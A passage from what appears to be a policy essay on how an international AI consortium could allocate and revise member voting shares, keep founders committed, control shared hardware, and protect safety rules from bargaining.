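Leaving out population would raise the large founder's average to 45 percent, while leaving out computing power would reduce it to about 22 percent. That 23-point difference is larger than the 17 points the founder stood to lose in the example. Governments that had agreed on automatic adjustment could therefore still fight over most of the outcome.

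**Population** is fairly easy to count, and allocating votes by it treats people equally. But a small country that supplies something essential, such as the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, would get very few votes.

**Money** could mean the size of a member's economy or what it pays into the consortium. Selling votes at a fixed price favours rich countries, as *The Global Democratic Deficit* found at the IMF. Members could instead measure contributions as a percentage of GDP, so that poor countries get credit for a comparable effort.

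**Computing power** is the measure closest to what the consortium needs, but it favours the countries that already lead in AI. It would also reward governments for building data centres just to gain votes, even though the project is meant to restrain an AI race. Members would have to decide who gets credit for shared hardware. If the credit went to the host country, a founder could gain votes from equipment that others had helped pay for.

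Basing voting shares on **exposure to harm** would give more say to people with the most to lose from a bad decision. But there is no agreed measure of exposure, and every government would have reason to exaggerate its own. A country that neglected its computer security might even gain votes. Members could instead give exposed countries a right to be heard, or a veto over questions directly about their own power stations or water supply.

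The ECB's combination of population and GDP is simpler and harder to manipulate. In the example, it would give the large founder 25 percent, the other founders together 16 percent and later members 59 percent. The large founder would probably insist on adding computing power or contributions to the formula.

The founders would choose the first measure, and each would know roughly how it would fare under every option, as the US Treasury did with the first IMF formula. They would have more reason to choose fairly if the measure first applied many years later, because they could not predict who would gain.

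Revising the measure creates a similar problem. Requiring the large founder's consent would restore its veto, while requiring only a simple majority would let a founder with 52 percent of the votes rewrite the measure alone. As a compromise, an independent panel could propose revisions, which would need two thirds of the votes and a majority of members to pass, and would take effect only after the next scheduled adjustment. An outside body could supply the data, as the European Commission does for the ECB. The advisor could help with the calculations, but members would need to check them without it, because whoever controlled its settings might otherwise influence the votes.

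### Would founders join, stay and obey?

A founder that supplies most of the money and hardware may refuse to join a consortium that will later take away its majority. Koremenos finds it unsurprising that powerful states ask for greater procedural rights before they pay a disproportionate share of the cost. The consortium could offer those rights for a limited time by fixing shares for the first few years, then gradually reducing the founder's share to no less than 34 percent, just enough to block decisions that need two thirds of the vote. The United States made a similar trade at Intelsat.

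Refusing to promise later changes could also have a downside for the founder. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives up an opportunity when it joins an agreement that is hard to leave. Such a state will often ask for a larger share of the benefits at the start, or for an easier way out, such as a sunset clause. A founder that wanted India as a member might therefore have to choose between giving it more votes now and promising to adjust them later. This pressure would not help a poor country whose membership the founder did not need.

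Founders might also join and later leave. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, note that governments may not honour what their predecessors signed, citing the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. If a founder was due to lose its first votes in year ten, the government that agreed to give them up might be out of office by then.

A treaty can make leaving less attractive. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member withdraws. Kouroutakis cites an OECD study of 2,061 investment treaties, 97 percent of which extended some protection after the treaty ended. A consortium could similarly require a departing member to observe its limits on training rival systems for some years after leaving. It should probably exempt a member if the others had blocked an increase in its votes, since the threat to leave might be its only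 leverage.

Survival clauses work for investors partly because investors can take a government to arbitration, but a tribunal could not easily make a large state open its data centres to inspectors. A founder could also ignore an agreement that was about to expire and expect the others to run out of time. Automatic adjustment is better than expiry because the new shares take effect without a new treaty, and a founder that resists them has to break a rule openly.

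Control of the hardware is the hardest of these problems. Forethought's draft would put half the project's computing power in the United States and the other half in other founding countries. Later members would have none of it on their territory, even if they came to hold half the votes. If the United States ordered its data centres to ignore a decision, the rules on voting shares could not stop it.

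Shared shutdown switches and split encryption keys would help, but the draft gives those only to founders. A consortium that moved votes to later members would also need to move some keys and hardware to them. It would then have to verify that the former holders had destroyed their old keys, which is difficult. Whoever has the most soldiers near the building could still end up with physical control. But a founder that had to seize equipment in public would risk losing its partners' chips and markets, a much greater risk than it would face if it could quietly ignore a vote.

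### Separate rules for shares and safety

Frequent renegotiation could weaken safety rules by turning them into bargaining chips. A founder might accept fewer votes if the others agreed to loosen limits on dangerous questions. If the whole agreement expired, the limits would expire too.

Nuclear arms control shows how an agreement can expire before its parties negotiate a replacement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. By late September, that period had passed, no nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries was in effect, and the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks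 Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

A consortium could avoid this by giving only its shares an expiry date. Kouroutakis describes a nuclear agreement between Australia and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in which some provisions outlast the agreement. They apply for as long as the nuclear material or equipment they cover remains in the other party's territory. Safety rules for an advisor could likewise bind members for as long as any of them had a copy of the model.

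The founding rules could also set different thresholds for changing shares and changing safety rules. Suppose that shares adjusted automatically, but loosening a safety rule took 75 percent of the votes. In the worked example, the large founder and later members would each have more than 25 percent both before and after the shares changed, so either could block a looser rule. Forethought's draft sets the same threshold, two thirds of the votes, for treaty amendments and for the project's safety policy.

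Tightening safety rules should be easier. A simple majority could do it, and members with 30 percent of the votes could order a temporary halt. But a member could threaten a halt to get its way in a dispute over voting shares. To limit this, the rules could end a halt after 60 days unless a majority extended it, and make the members that ordered it wait before ordering another.

Some safety rules would need regular revision. Under the draft, for example, the project could change its limit on training runs as algorithms improved. The treaty could fix the purpose of the limit and let a technical committee set the figure, so members would not have to reopen the founding agreement each time the figure changed.

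A few rules would concern both safety and power. For example, a ban on questions about how viruses spread would also deny some members answers they wanted. A founder could defend almost any privilege by calling it a safety measure and claiming the higher threshold.

An independent tribunal could decide which threshold applied. Similarly, if the United States and Euratom cannot agree which obligations should continue after their nuclear cooperation agreement ends, arbitrators decide. A consortium's tribunal would need judges whom the founders could not appoint or remove on their own.
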